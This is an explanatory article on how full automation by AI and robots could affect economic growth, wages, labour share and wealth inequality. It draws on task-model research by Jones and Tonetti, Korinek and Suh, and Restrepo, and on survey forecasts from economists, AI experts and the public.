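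Brooks expects a longer wait. He argues on his blog that technologies that reshaped the world economy, such as domestic electrification and container shipping, each took more than 50 years of continuous large-scale deployment to do so. Unlike those technologies, capable robots could supply the labour for their own expansion. But people would have to build and staff the factories that make the first robots, so his precedents apply best to the early years.

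## What full automation does to output and wages in economic models

Capable robots would raise output, but by how much depends on how much work still needs people. Economists study this with task models, which treat production as a combination of many tasks. Joseph Zeira started this line of research in 1998, and Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used a task model to study AI in 2019. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds on that work and uses American data to estimate how much AI might speed up growth.

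### Why the last tasks matter most

In a task model, total output Y depends on the amount y(i) of each task i:

Y = [average of y(i)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Below 1, tasks are poor substitutes. An airline that doubles its pilots but not its mechanics can't run twice as many flights. With σ = 0.5 the formula becomes simpler:

Y = 1 / [average of 1/y(i)]

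Average speed follows the same rule. A traveller who covers nine-tenths of a route instantly and walks the rest still takes a tenth as long as someone who walks the whole way.

Suppose people do every task at first, and y(i) is 1 throughout, so Y is also 1. Machines then make 90% of tasks free and unlimited. These tasks add nothing to the average of 1/y(i), so only the remaining tenth counts. If the workers there carry on as before and the displaced workers do nothing,

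Y = 1 / (0.1 × 1) = 10

If all the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks has ten times as many workers, and

Y = 1 / (0.1 × 1/10) = 100

The table repeats the calculation for other shares of tasks, and for the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer.

| Tasks that become free | σ = 0.5, workers stay | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers stay | σ = 0.3, workers move |
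|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 7 times | 720 times |
| 100% | no limit from labour | no limit from labour | no limit from labour | no limit from labour |

Raising the share of tasks automated from 90% to 99% multiplies output by as much as raising it from zero to 90%. Labour stops limiting output only at 100%, when machines, energy and materials become the limit. Growth therefore depends far more on when machines take over the last few tasks than on when they take over most of them. An AI that meets the TED-AI test of being able to do 95% of remote jobs might still leave many bottleneck tasks in the wider economy.

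Tasks are hard to count, so Jones and Tonetti also do the calculation with shares of spending. Software accounts for about 2% of American output. If AI did all of today's software tasks with infinite productivity, output would rise by only about 2% with σ = 0.5. If AI did the same for all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of output, output would rise by less than a fifth with σ = 0.3, rise by half with σ = 0.5, and more than triple with σ = 0.75.

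In these figures, the displaced office workers stay idle. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and the supply of machines there stayed the same, output would rise by about half with σ = 0.3 and double with σ = 0.5. The calculation also leaves out inventions, although AI that did all cognitive work would presumably do research too.

### The case for explosive growth

If an economy doubles its workers, machines and buildings, it should produce twice as much with the same technology. But it also has twice as many researchers, and every factory can use their discoveries, so output eventually more than doubles. This feedback has been weak in modern economies because higher output doesn't lead to more people. If machines can do all the work, including research, a growing economy can expand its workforce by building more machines, which would strengthen the feedback.

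Tom Davidson examined this argument in his 2021 report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, and Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the debate in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). The economists Korinek and Suh present a formal version in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). In their model, once machines do enough of both production and research, growth keeps accelerating and output becomes infinite within a finite time. As with the software and capital calculations, some physical limit would have to stop the growth before then.

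The economist Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a calmer result. In his model AI can do all work, given enough computing power, and the economy also uses computing power for science. In the long run,

growth of output = growth of computing power × (1 + 1/β)

where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If computing power grows by 30% a year and β is 3, output grows by 40% a year. That is explosive growth by the usual definition, but it stays at 40%, and Restrepo concludes that there need be no runaway acceleration.

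That conclusion depends on treating the growth of computing power as given. If the economy spent a fixed share of its output on chips, and the cost of chips stayed the same, each improvement in technology would raise spending on chips and make computing power grow faster. Restrepo's equations would then produce the same acceleration as Korinek and Suh's. Whether growth is steady or runaway therefore depends on how quickly extra income can be turned into more chips, power plants and factories, and the time it takes to build these suggests substantial delays.

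Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a simulation that tries to include several of these constraints. It has three linked parts:

- Spending on chips and on hardware and software research increases effective compute.
- Effective compute determines which tasks AI can do and how much of each it can supply.
- Automated and human work combine with capital to produce output, part of which pays for more AI.

Users can change how difficult full automation is, how easily one task can substitute for another, how limited hardware is, and how much it costs to expand production quickly. The model then calculates yearly output, consumption, investment, the share of tasks that AI does, and how chips are divided between training and running AI. It can also include a fixed resource such as land. The model assumes that displaced workers either all move smoothly to the remaining tasks or all leave work permanently.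 In the free-tasks example above, output was multiplied by 100 in the first case and by 10 in the second.

*GATE* makes several assumptions that favour rapid growth. A single planner chooses investment for everyone's benefit and, in the basic version, knows how AI will develop. Real investors don't know this, and they don't receive all the benefits of their research. Users can add uncertainty or make the planner undervalue research, either of which would normally reduce investment. The model also measures all AI progress by effective compute, with no limits on data and no distinction between physical and mental tasks. But it omits productivity growth from sources other than AI, which makes its growth too low. GATE is therefore more useful for seeing which assumptions produce rapid growth than for predicting when it will come.

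### The case for slow growth from weak links

Jones and Tonetti take history as evidence that bottleneck tasks, which they call weak links, restrain growth for a long time. They estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. The economy grew at a fairly steady pace over that period, even though machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they did. If machines had taken over no more tasks after 1950, at least 87% of later productivity growth would have disappeared, even with the existing machines still improving.

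The estimates of automation come from ChatGPT, which listed tasks in each industry and judged how much of each task machines did in different years. Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement". If automation proceeded at half the estimated rate, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improved in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The claim that machines improved much faster than people therefore depends heavily on these uncertain estimates.

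For the future, they simulate an economy in which machines increasingly take over both production and research. In one version, machines improve at the historical rate for all private business. Growth is still only 2.5% a year in 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been without any acceleration. The distant future depends on the last tasks:

| What happens to the last tasks | Eventual growth | Eventual labour share |
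|---|---|---|
| People always do 3% of tasks | falls to the rate at which people improve, 0.5% a year | 100% |
| The share of tasks that people do approaches zero but never reaches it | rises towards 19% a year | about 64% |
| Machines take over every task | explosive | zero |

Workers receive everything in the top row because machine-made output becomes so plentiful and cheap that people spend almost all their money on the few things that still need human work.

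In the other version, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth is nearly 10% a year in 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some tasks. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth at 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate of 2%, so its dates are probably too early even if its other assumptions are right.

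The two versions have the same elasticity of 0.3, so the slow result requires both weak links and machines that keep improving at their historical rate. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Charles Jones, disputes the second condition. It predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because automation will come earlier than Jones considers. The fastest scenario it discusses reaches 13% by then, more than the figure in the March draft. The draft warns that its numbers may change, as they have before. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites an earlier version in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might be detectable some time after 2100.

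In the slow version of Jones and Tonetti's model, the share of tasks that people do initially shrinks by about 1.7% a year. If it kept shrinking at that rate from 19% in 2023, people would still do about 13% of tasks in 2047, the year by which respondents to the 2023 survey gave even odds of HLMI. At the computer industry's starting rate of 4%, they would do about 7%. A forecaster who expects machines to do nearly everything soon after 2047 therefore expects a much sharper break with the past than either version contains.

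Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, uses research to show why such a break is hard. Computers can invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will accelerate sharply only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links. This is a good reason to expect a slow approach to full automation, but not slow growth afterwards, because in Jones and Tonetti's model growth also explodes once machines do every task. HLMI could still come long before growth explodes, because weak links limit output until machines actually do the work.

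The economist William Nordhaus looked in economic data for early signs of accelerating growth, such as a rising share of income going to capital, and concluded in 2021 that an acceleration was not near. Growth figures alone can't show what will happen in the longer term, because in Jones and Tonetti's slow version, the three possible futures have almost the same growth for the next 75 years, whether or not people keep the last 3% of tasks.

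### When wages rise and when they collapse

Korinek and Suh use a task model to work out wages. In the model, a machine does an automated task as well as a worker does, but only people can do the other tasks. The table uses their formulas for an economy with ten machines per worker and σ = 0.5. Output and wages are both 1 when machines can't do any task.

| Tasks that machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
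|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1 | 9% |

Automation raises wages at first because plentiful machines do some tasks while scarce workers concentrate on the others. Once more than about 70% of tasks are automated, too many workers compete for the rest, and wages fall. At 91%, so few human tasks remain that some workers go back to doing the same work as machines. A worker then earns only what a machine earns, and automating the last 9% of tasks changes neither wages nor output.

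More machines can postpone the fall in wages. With 100 machines per worker instead of ten, the wage at 90% automation would be about 30 instead of 1.2, but at 100% automation it would still be 1. Extra machines make people's work more valuable as long as some tasks still need people. Once machines can do every task, adding more raises output but not wages.

Whether wages fall before full automation therefore depends on a race between automation and investment. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of it:

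| Scenario | Speed of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | the share of tasks only people can do shrinks by 1% a year | rise with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | machines can do everything within 20 years | rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are over |
| Aggressive AGI | machines can do everything within 5 years | collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail stays human | collapse, then start to recover after about 9 years |

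Anton Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) concludes from the last scenario that rapid automation can lower wages even if machines never take over everything. This matters because the surveys forecast a long gap between the automation of all tasks and the automation of all occupations. If most work were automated quickly and the rest took decades, wages could collapse at the start of the gap and rise again during it.

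After wages collapse in the baseline AGI scenario, output grows by 18% a year, which is high but not explosive. This figure comes from the model's settings, not from data about AI. In the model, capital produces half its own value every year, compared with about a third today, people reinvest 56% of output, and a tenth of capital wears out each year. Together these give a growth rate of 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.18. Under the same settings, wages settle at about 36% of their starting level while output keeps growing.

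In Korinek and Suh's model, wages are higher if machines also do research, because better technology raises both wages and the returns to machines. Slowing automation could also benefit workers considerably, but it would reduce output by a growing percentage.

### Computing costs as a ceiling on pay

Restrepo calculates pay after AI can do all economically valuable work. Even then, AI needs computing power, which is scarce, and a worker who does a job frees that computing power for something else. The wage settles at

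wage = value of a unit of computing power × units needed to replicate the work

Human work still has value, but no wage can stay for long above the cost of the computing power AI would need to do the same work, because an employer would switch to AI. A person therefore earns the most in the job that would take AI the most computing power, which may not be the job that takes the most human effort.

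For example, suppose an AI accelerator (a chip for running AI) can do an hour of a bookkeeper's work in one hour and rents for $3 an hour. A bookkeeper could then earn no more than about $3 an hour, or $6,000 for a year of 2,000 hours.

The wage ceiling is higher for a physical job because the employer also has to pay for a robot. Suppose the earlier $37,000 robot, which works at a third of human speed and does 2,000 hours' worth of human work a year, lasts three years. It then costs about $6 for each hour of human work it replaces. If it also needs an accelerator for the three hours it takes to do that work, that adds $9, so the ceiling is about $15 an hour plus power and repairs.

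If an accelerator that rents for $3 an hour could replace a bookkeeper who earns $50 an hour, competition among firms would push the rent close to $50. Rents would fall only as manufacturers made more chips or programmers found ways to do the work with less computing power. Korinek and Suh expect computing power to earn very high returns during such a shortage, which they think could last a long time.

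Restrepo distinguishes two paths, depending on whether computing power or algorithms are the constraint. If computing power is the constraint, total wages rise throughout the transition, although pay for particular skills falls for a time when AI takes over some of their tasks. If algorithms are the constraint, there is already enough computing power when AI learns a new job, so pay drops suddenly for the people who do it. People whose skills AI still lacks may earn a large premium. A forecast in which software improves on a fixed stock of chips is closer to the first path, and one in which robots still need better software but data centres have spare capacity is closer to the second.

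The labour share tends to zero in either case, because the number of people stays roughly the same while computing power grows. How quickly this happens depends on how much computing power is needed to replace a person. Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹. Eight billion brains would therefore have between 8,000 and 8 million times the computing power of today's computers. If computing power doubled every year and AI needed as much of it as a brain does, computers would take 13 to 23 years to match all those people. The labour share could be as high as a half at that point, and its upper limit would take more than three further doublings to fall below a tenth. If AI needed less computing power than a brain, the share would fall sooner.

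Pay doesn't have to fall just because workers' share does. Restrepo argues that total wages can't end up below their level before AGI, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. Wages do fall by 64% in Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario, but that result uses a different starting point. Restrepo compares the future with an economy that has workers but no machines or computers. The table above is consistent with his argument on that comparison, because the wage is 1 both before any automation and after full automation. Korinek and Suh start from an economy that already has plenty of machines, which make workers more productive.

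Real workers resemble those in Korinek and Suh's model. To reproduce their old living standards in a zone without AI, they would need tractors, buildings and land, and they would have to outbid firms that could use the same things with AI. Restrepo acknowledges that his guarantee fails if production also needs other scarce resources, although he expects AI to make many of these more plentiful.

When AI also does science, Restrepo's equations imply that wages keep growing, because better technology makes computing power more valuable. In the earlier example with 30% growth in computing power and β = 3, wages would grow by 10% a year while output grew by 40%. Workers would get richer quickly, but their share of total income would eventually fall to almost zero.

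### Land and the preference for people

Land, minerals or energy may limit output even if labour no longer does. Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply that earns 10% of all income. In their business-as-usual scenario, wages then peak after about ten years, and after 25 years workers earn only as much as machines. Without the fixed resource, wages in that scenario grow forever. The resource makes each additional machine less productive, so investment slows and fails to keep up with automation.

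Land also provides income for its owners, who might include ordinary households or governments. But natural resources now earn only about 5% of world income, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. They expect that share to rise towards 100% if robot factories and solar panels fill the planet, though perhaps not for a long time.

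A preference for services provided by humans would help workers more directly, because it could preserve some jobs even after HLMI. Korinek and Suh call such jobs "nostalgic" and give priests and judges as examples. If there are enough of these jobs, wages can keep growing even when full automation is technically possible.

Restrepo is more sceptical and thinks that enough computing power could make up for the lack of a human touch, for instance with an AI therapist that is always available and knows the patient perfectly. He divides work into bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which need not. In his model, AI eventually takes over all bottleneck work, such as producing energy, while people may keep some supplementary work, such as live performance. But their pay can't exceed the cost of the computing power that would replace them.

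The disagreement is over whether customers would switch to AI once it was good and cheap enough. If they would, Restrepo's ceiling holds. But if they want a human priest or musician however good the machine is, no amount of computing power can replace that person. The effect on total wages then depends on how much people spend on human service as they get richer. If that spending rises at least as fast as income, the labour share can stay high. If people buy a few more concert tickets and spend the rest of their extra income on machine-made goods, the labour share still approaches zero.

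### Who owns the machines

If nearly all income goes to capital, people's living standards depend mainly on what they own. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because when the rich built more machines, each machine became less valuable and workers became more valuable, which limited the concentration. They expect full automation to remove this limit, because additional machines would no longer need workers.

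Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital, and everyone's capital earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. But poorer owners hold much of their wealth in houses, which contribute little to an automated economy, while the Gini coefficient for ownership of company shares is well over 0.9. They suggest that the coefficient for income could therefore reach about 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

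Different saving habits could widen the gap further. Suppose one family reinvests 90% of its income from capital and another reinvests 60%. Over about 50 years, the first family's fortune doubles relative to the second's at a 5% return, and grows about 14-fold relative to it at a 20% return. The rich may also get better returns, since the fastest-growing companies often stay private. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now. Poor countries would also lose a way to catch up, because they have grown by combining foreign machines and methods with their own workers.

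Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that the capital share can rise without reaching 100%. He accepts that AI may make labour easier to replace, but says the share could stop at 60% or 70%. To reach 100%, machines must substitute perfectly for people throughout the economy, or capital must keep growing forever. Endless growth would require the return on capital to stay high enough to cover depreciation and make saving worthwhile, however much capital already existed. Land could prevent that, and so could rapid progress, because it makes existing machines obsolete.

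This objection's point about perfect substitution is weak if machines can do every task. In Korinek and Suh's model, tasks are poor substitutes for one another, but workers and machines become perfect substitutes once machines can do every task. Past measurements of how easily firms replace workers come from economies where machines couldn't do most jobs, so they don't show what would happen if machines could do them all.

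The limited supply of land is a better reason to doubt that labour's share of income would fall to exactly zero, but the share could still be tiny. The table uses Korinek and Suh's formula for a fully automated economy in which a fixed resource stops growth. It keeps their other settings, with one unit of the resource per worker.

| Share of income for the fixed resource | Labour share when growth stops |
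|---|---|
| 10% | less than 0.001% |
| 30% | 3% |
| 50% | 16% |

Albrecht's correction would make almost no practical difference at a resource share near today's 5%. Obsolescence matters more. With Korinek and Suh's settings, capital keeps growing as long as it loses less than 46% of its value each year. A loss of 30% a year would reduce growth from 18% to 8%, and labour would still matter for decades.

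That period matters for Albrecht's other objection, which is about taxes. Trammell and Patel propose a high, progressive tax on capital as essentially the only way to limit inequality after full automation. Albrecht replies that, as long as production needs both workers and machines, such a tax reduces investment and therefore wages. The two sides are partly discussing different periods, since a capital tax would hurt workers most before machines could replace them, but workers would need the money most afterwards. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would also slow growth in a fully automated economy, but they think it would still be worthwhile.

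If growth were fast, even modest redistribution could support a high standard of living. If a government paid out 5% of output in equal shares, the population stayed constant, and output grew 18% a year, each person's payment would match today's average output per person after about 18 years. Inequality could still be extreme, and the government would have to keep collecting the tax that funds the payments. Trammell and Patel warn that investors could avoid the tax by moving capital abroad, and that high returns would let them do so faster. If capital earned 100% a year, an investor who sent all new investment to a low-tax country could within a year have twice as much capital there as in the high-tax country.

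## What economists and other forecasters expect for growth, jobs and wealth

Growth models can produce anything from a modest rise in output to explosive growth, depending on their assumptions about the last few tasks to be automated. Economists who give their own forecasts mostly expect growth much closer to past rates, even if AI advances very quickly.

The most detailed forecasts come from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the study surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the American public. Answering took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an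 hour.

Of the 4,866 economists and AI experts invited, 147 (about 3%) finished the survey, and some of those turned out not to meet the criteria. The economists who answered were younger and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues corrected for experience and location, which changed the results little, but no such correction can show whether people with unusual views on AI were more willing to spend a working day on the subject.

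### Three scenarios for 2030

Respondents gave an overall forecast for the United States and then a separate one for each of three scenarios. The scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030, not how widely people use it. AI counts as able to do something only if it can do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews the literature as well as a capable PhD student | Autonomous laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | Autonomous researchers cut years of work to months or days |
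| Freelance software jobs | Half of those that take a person a day | Almost all of those that take five days | Better than every freelance engineer |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Wash dishes as fast as people | Help in any home or factory in the world |
| Probability: economists | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Probability: AI experts | 38% | 46% | 16% |
| Probability: superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% |
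| Probability: public | 41% | 41% | 18% |

Forecasts vary much more within each group than between groups. A quarter of the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

These probabilities are easy to misread because respondents had to say which scenario a panel of experts would judge the best overall match for 2030. The slowest option, "slow", already includes AI that does half of all day-long freelance programming jobs, so a respondent who expects AI to stall has to choose it too. The economists' 61% for moderate or rapid progress is therefore the chance that 2030 will look more like one of those two scenarios than like the slow one, not the chance that all the abilities in the moderate scenario will exist. The scenarios also combine robots with software, although one could advance much faster than the other. The same objections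 apply to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute that has also used these scenarios.

### The forecasts

The first figure in each table cell is the group's median overall forecast, and the second is its median forecast for the rapid scenario. Growth is the yearly average over five years. Participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6% in January 2025. The richest tenth of households held 71.2% of wealth in 2023.

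| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% / 3.3% | 2.5% / 3.7% | 2.5% / 3.7% | 2.4% / 3.5% |
| Growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% / 3.5% | 3.0% / 5.3% | 2.5% / 4.0% | 2.8% / 4.5% |
| Participation, 2030 | 61.0% / 59.3% | 61.3% / 60.0% | 62.0% / 59.0% | 62.0% / 60.2% |
| Participation, 2050 | 58.3% / 55.0% | 59.7% / 54.0% | 58.2% / 54.6% | 60.0% / 58.0% |
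| Wealth of richest tenth, 2030 | 73.2% / 75.0% | 72.9% / 75.0% | 72.1% / 74.4% | 72.0% / 75.0% |
| Wealth of richest tenth, 2050 | 75.0% / 80.0% | 75.0% / 80.1% | 74.5% / 75.0% | 75.0% / 80.0% |

The economists' overall growth forecast of 2.5% is about a percentage point higher than the two long-range forecasts that Karger and colleagues use for comparison, which put growth in the late 2040s at 1.3% and 1.6%. Official forecasters expect growth to slow as the population ages, while the economists' forecasts look similar to growth in recent years.

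Each of the rapid-scenario medians has a historical precedent. The American economy grew by about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973. Labor force participation was last below 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs, and the richest tenth last held 80% of wealth in 1939, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study.

The forecasts cover a wide range of outcomes around the medians. For the rapid scenario, the typical economist gave an 80% chance that growth in the late 2040s would be between 1% and 7% a year, and that participation in 2050 would be between 45.5% and 61%. Averaging the economists' individual distributions gives a 14% chance that participation falls below 45%. The AI experts' median growth forecast for the late 2040s in this scenario was 5.3%, but a quarter of them gave central forecasts of 10% or more.

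Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI in the rapid scenario. They take the difference between the economists' forecasts of labor force participation in 2050 in the rapid and slow scenarios (55.0% and 59.2%) and apply it to today's 270 million people aged 16 and over. That gives about 11 million, which they round down. "Lost jobs" is a loose label, because participation also falls when people retire early or can afford not to work. The economists don't expect mass unemployment in the rapid scenario, with a median forecast of 6% for 2050, compared with 8% for the AI experts.

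They do expect workers to get a smaller part of a bigger economy. In the rapid scenario their median labour share falls from 55% to 45% by 2050, and the median household's income rises from $80,610 in 2023 to $100,000 after inflation, an increase of 24%. Over roughly the same period, growth of about 3.4% a year would make output 2.3 times as large. Even with the lower labour share, total pay would rise by almost 90%:

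2.3 × 45 / 55.5 ≈ 1.87

A larger number of households would absorb some of that increase. The rest would have to go mainly to people who already earn more than average, unless the economists answered the questions without checking that their answers were consistent. The AI experts expect faster growth than the economists do, but a lower labour share (40%) and a lower median income ($95,000).

The economists also expect work to move towards care and services, which would employ 57% of the labour force by 2050 in the rapid scenario, compared with 8% for skilled trades and industry. The public expects the share of care and service jobs to fall to 42%.

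### Why even rapid progress brings so little growth

No group's median forecast is close to explosive growth of 30% a year. *Explosive growth from AI automation*, by contrast, puts the chance of such growth by 2100 at about 50% if AI can broadly replace human labour.

The dates explain part of the difference. The forecasts for 2030 cover average growth from 2025 to 2029, but the rapid scenario only has to be in place by the end of 2030. Most of those years would pass before AI had the scenario's abilities, so the 3.3% forecast is weak evidence of what economists think those abilities would do. The forecasts for 2045 to 2049 are much better evidence.

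In their written explanations, economists cited slow adoption most often. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity measurably. Consistent with this, they expect workers in the rapid scenario to use generative AI for 24% of working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050. But if slow adoption were the only thing holding growth back, growth should pick up as AI spreads, and their forecast rises only from 3.3% in the late 2020s to 3.5% in the late 2040s. They may expect the main gains after 2050, which is when they would come if AI took as long as electricity. Asking economists about growth in 2070 would show whether they expect a delayed boom or no boom at all.

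Bottleneck tasks could hold growth down for longer, and the task models can be used to check by how much. If output grew 3.4% a year instead of the 2% that economists forecast in the slow scenario, it would be about 40% higher by 2050. The table uses the earlier formula for free tasks to show what share of tasks machines would have to do for free to produce that gain.

| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | Displaced workers move to other tasks | Displaced workers stay idle |
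|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% | 29% |
| 0.3 | 21% | 55% |

In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Only the bottom right figure is compatible with machines doing most tasks, and it requires displaced workers to stay idle, which the economists' unemployment forecasts rule out. Bottlenecks therefore explain the forecasts only if machines do far fewer tasks than they could, or if machine labour stays scarce and expensive. Machine labour could stay scarce and expensive, because the scenario says only that AI costs no more than people do today. Economists also mentioned limited supplies of energy and chips, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. However, the calculation leaves out any gain from faster research, a prominent part of the scenario.

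The scenario also falls short of full automation, which would help explain the result. It has machines doing "most" tasks, and in Jones and Tonetti's model growth explodes only when machines do every task. Respondents also seem to have pictured something weaker than the description. Karger and colleagues found that those who departed from it usually assumed faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. But the description applies to 2030, and the growth forecast to fifteen or more years later. For this explanation to hold, AI researchers that can do years of work in days would have to leave important tasks unautomated for another two decades.

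Karger and colleagues acknowledge that showing respondents charts of past growth may also have lowered their forecasts through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. The AI experts saw the same charts, and a quarter of them still forecast growth of at least 10%, so the charts didn't prevent high answers. Relying on history isn't necessarily a mistake either, and several economists argued that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. But respondents who start from past growth rates and adjust them a little may never consider how relevant that record is once machines can do most of the work.

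Slow adoption and the influence of past trends on respondents' forecasts together probably explain more of the result than bottlenecks do, but the survey can't separate the three explanations. Karger and colleagues could come closer to separating them by hiding the charts from half of the respondents and adding a scenario in which machines do every task.

### Whether the dispute is about AI or about economics

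In 2025 Tom Cunningham argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by splitting up the variance of the economists' forecasts. Disagreement about how likely each scenario is accounts for 0.3% of the total variance in forecasts of growth in the late 2020s, while disagreement about growth within the same scenario accounts for 16%. Nearly all the rest is the uncertainty each economist expressed about their own forecast.

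This is good evidence that economists who agreed about AI in 2030 would still disagree about the economy. It is weaker evidence about 2050, because the scenarios don't specify what happens to AI after 2030. Two economists might both assume the rapid scenario, but one might expect machines to master every remaining task by 2040 while the other expects that never to happen. The calculation would count this difference as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues raise the similar concern that respondents could imagine different AI abilities under the same label, but they judge the effect to be small.

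LEAP respondents, who answered in February 2026, gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than the main survey's respondents did, but their economic forecasts were similar overall. Computer scientists, whom the main survey didn't include as a group, stood out with a median forecast of 50% for the participation rate in 2050 under the rapid scenario. A quarter of them forecast 30% or lower.

### The expert panel's longer view

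In April and May 2026, LEAP asked about AGI, meaning a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each one, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. (A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary speaks of beating top human performance instead, which is a higher bar.)

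The panel's well-known median date of 2050 is conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, at some point before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and gave dates on the assumption that this happens. The chance of AGI by each date is therefore lower than the conditional figures suggest:

| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
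| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. This is approximate, since the medians may come from different people, but it is a fairer figure to compare with forecasts that allow for AGI never arriving.

Panelists also rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. The experts gave a 35% chance that AI would be as important as electricity, a 24% chance that it would be as important as agriculture and an 11% chance that it would be as important as the emergence of humans. Among people who had answered the same question the previous summer, the average rating rose by 0.2 points for experts and 0.4 for superforecasters, on a scale where neighbouring levels are one point apart.

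The experts see about a one-in-three chance that AI will matter at least as much as farming did, but in February the LEAP experts' median forecast for growth in the late 2040s was only 3% a year. A median may not reflect an outcome with a one-in-three chance. However, the typical expert also gave a 90% chance that growth would be below about 6%, so many must expect AI to matter that much without causing explosive growth.

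Their expectations for daily life over the next 20 years are mixed:

| Expected effect in the United States | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's overall impact is positive | 58% | 70% | 42% |
| People get better at solving problems | 73% | 70% | 49% |
| People get worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68% | 51% | 67% |

### What the public and Anthropic's staff expect

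Americans are gloomier about work in general polls than in the survey by Karger and colleagues. Futurism's *Ordinary People Fear AI* cites a Stanford University report in which nearly two-thirds of American adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades. The same report found that 69% of experts but 21% of the public were optimistic about AI's economic effects. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent* describes widespread anxiety about job loss in a poll of 51,993 people that YouGov ran for Anthropic in late 2025. In the Karger survey, the public forecast higher labor force participation in 2050 than the economists did. These findings are partly compatible, because a person can expect fewer jobs and still expect most adults to have or want one. Respondents in the Karger survey had also seen how little participation has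 changed in the past.

The YouGov poll also gives a reason to expect slow adoption. Even for the tasks respondents thought AI could do best, such as research, Anthropic found that nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own work.

In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) directly compare the expectations of the public and people who build AI. In August 2026, they asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees mostly the same questions.

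| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own work that AI will be able to do by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their work by 2030 | 5% | over half |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% | 59% |

The second and third figures for US adults cover only people with jobs, and the last covers only those who use AI at work. The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do today. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups disagree much more about what AI will be able to do than about how those abilities would affect jobs.

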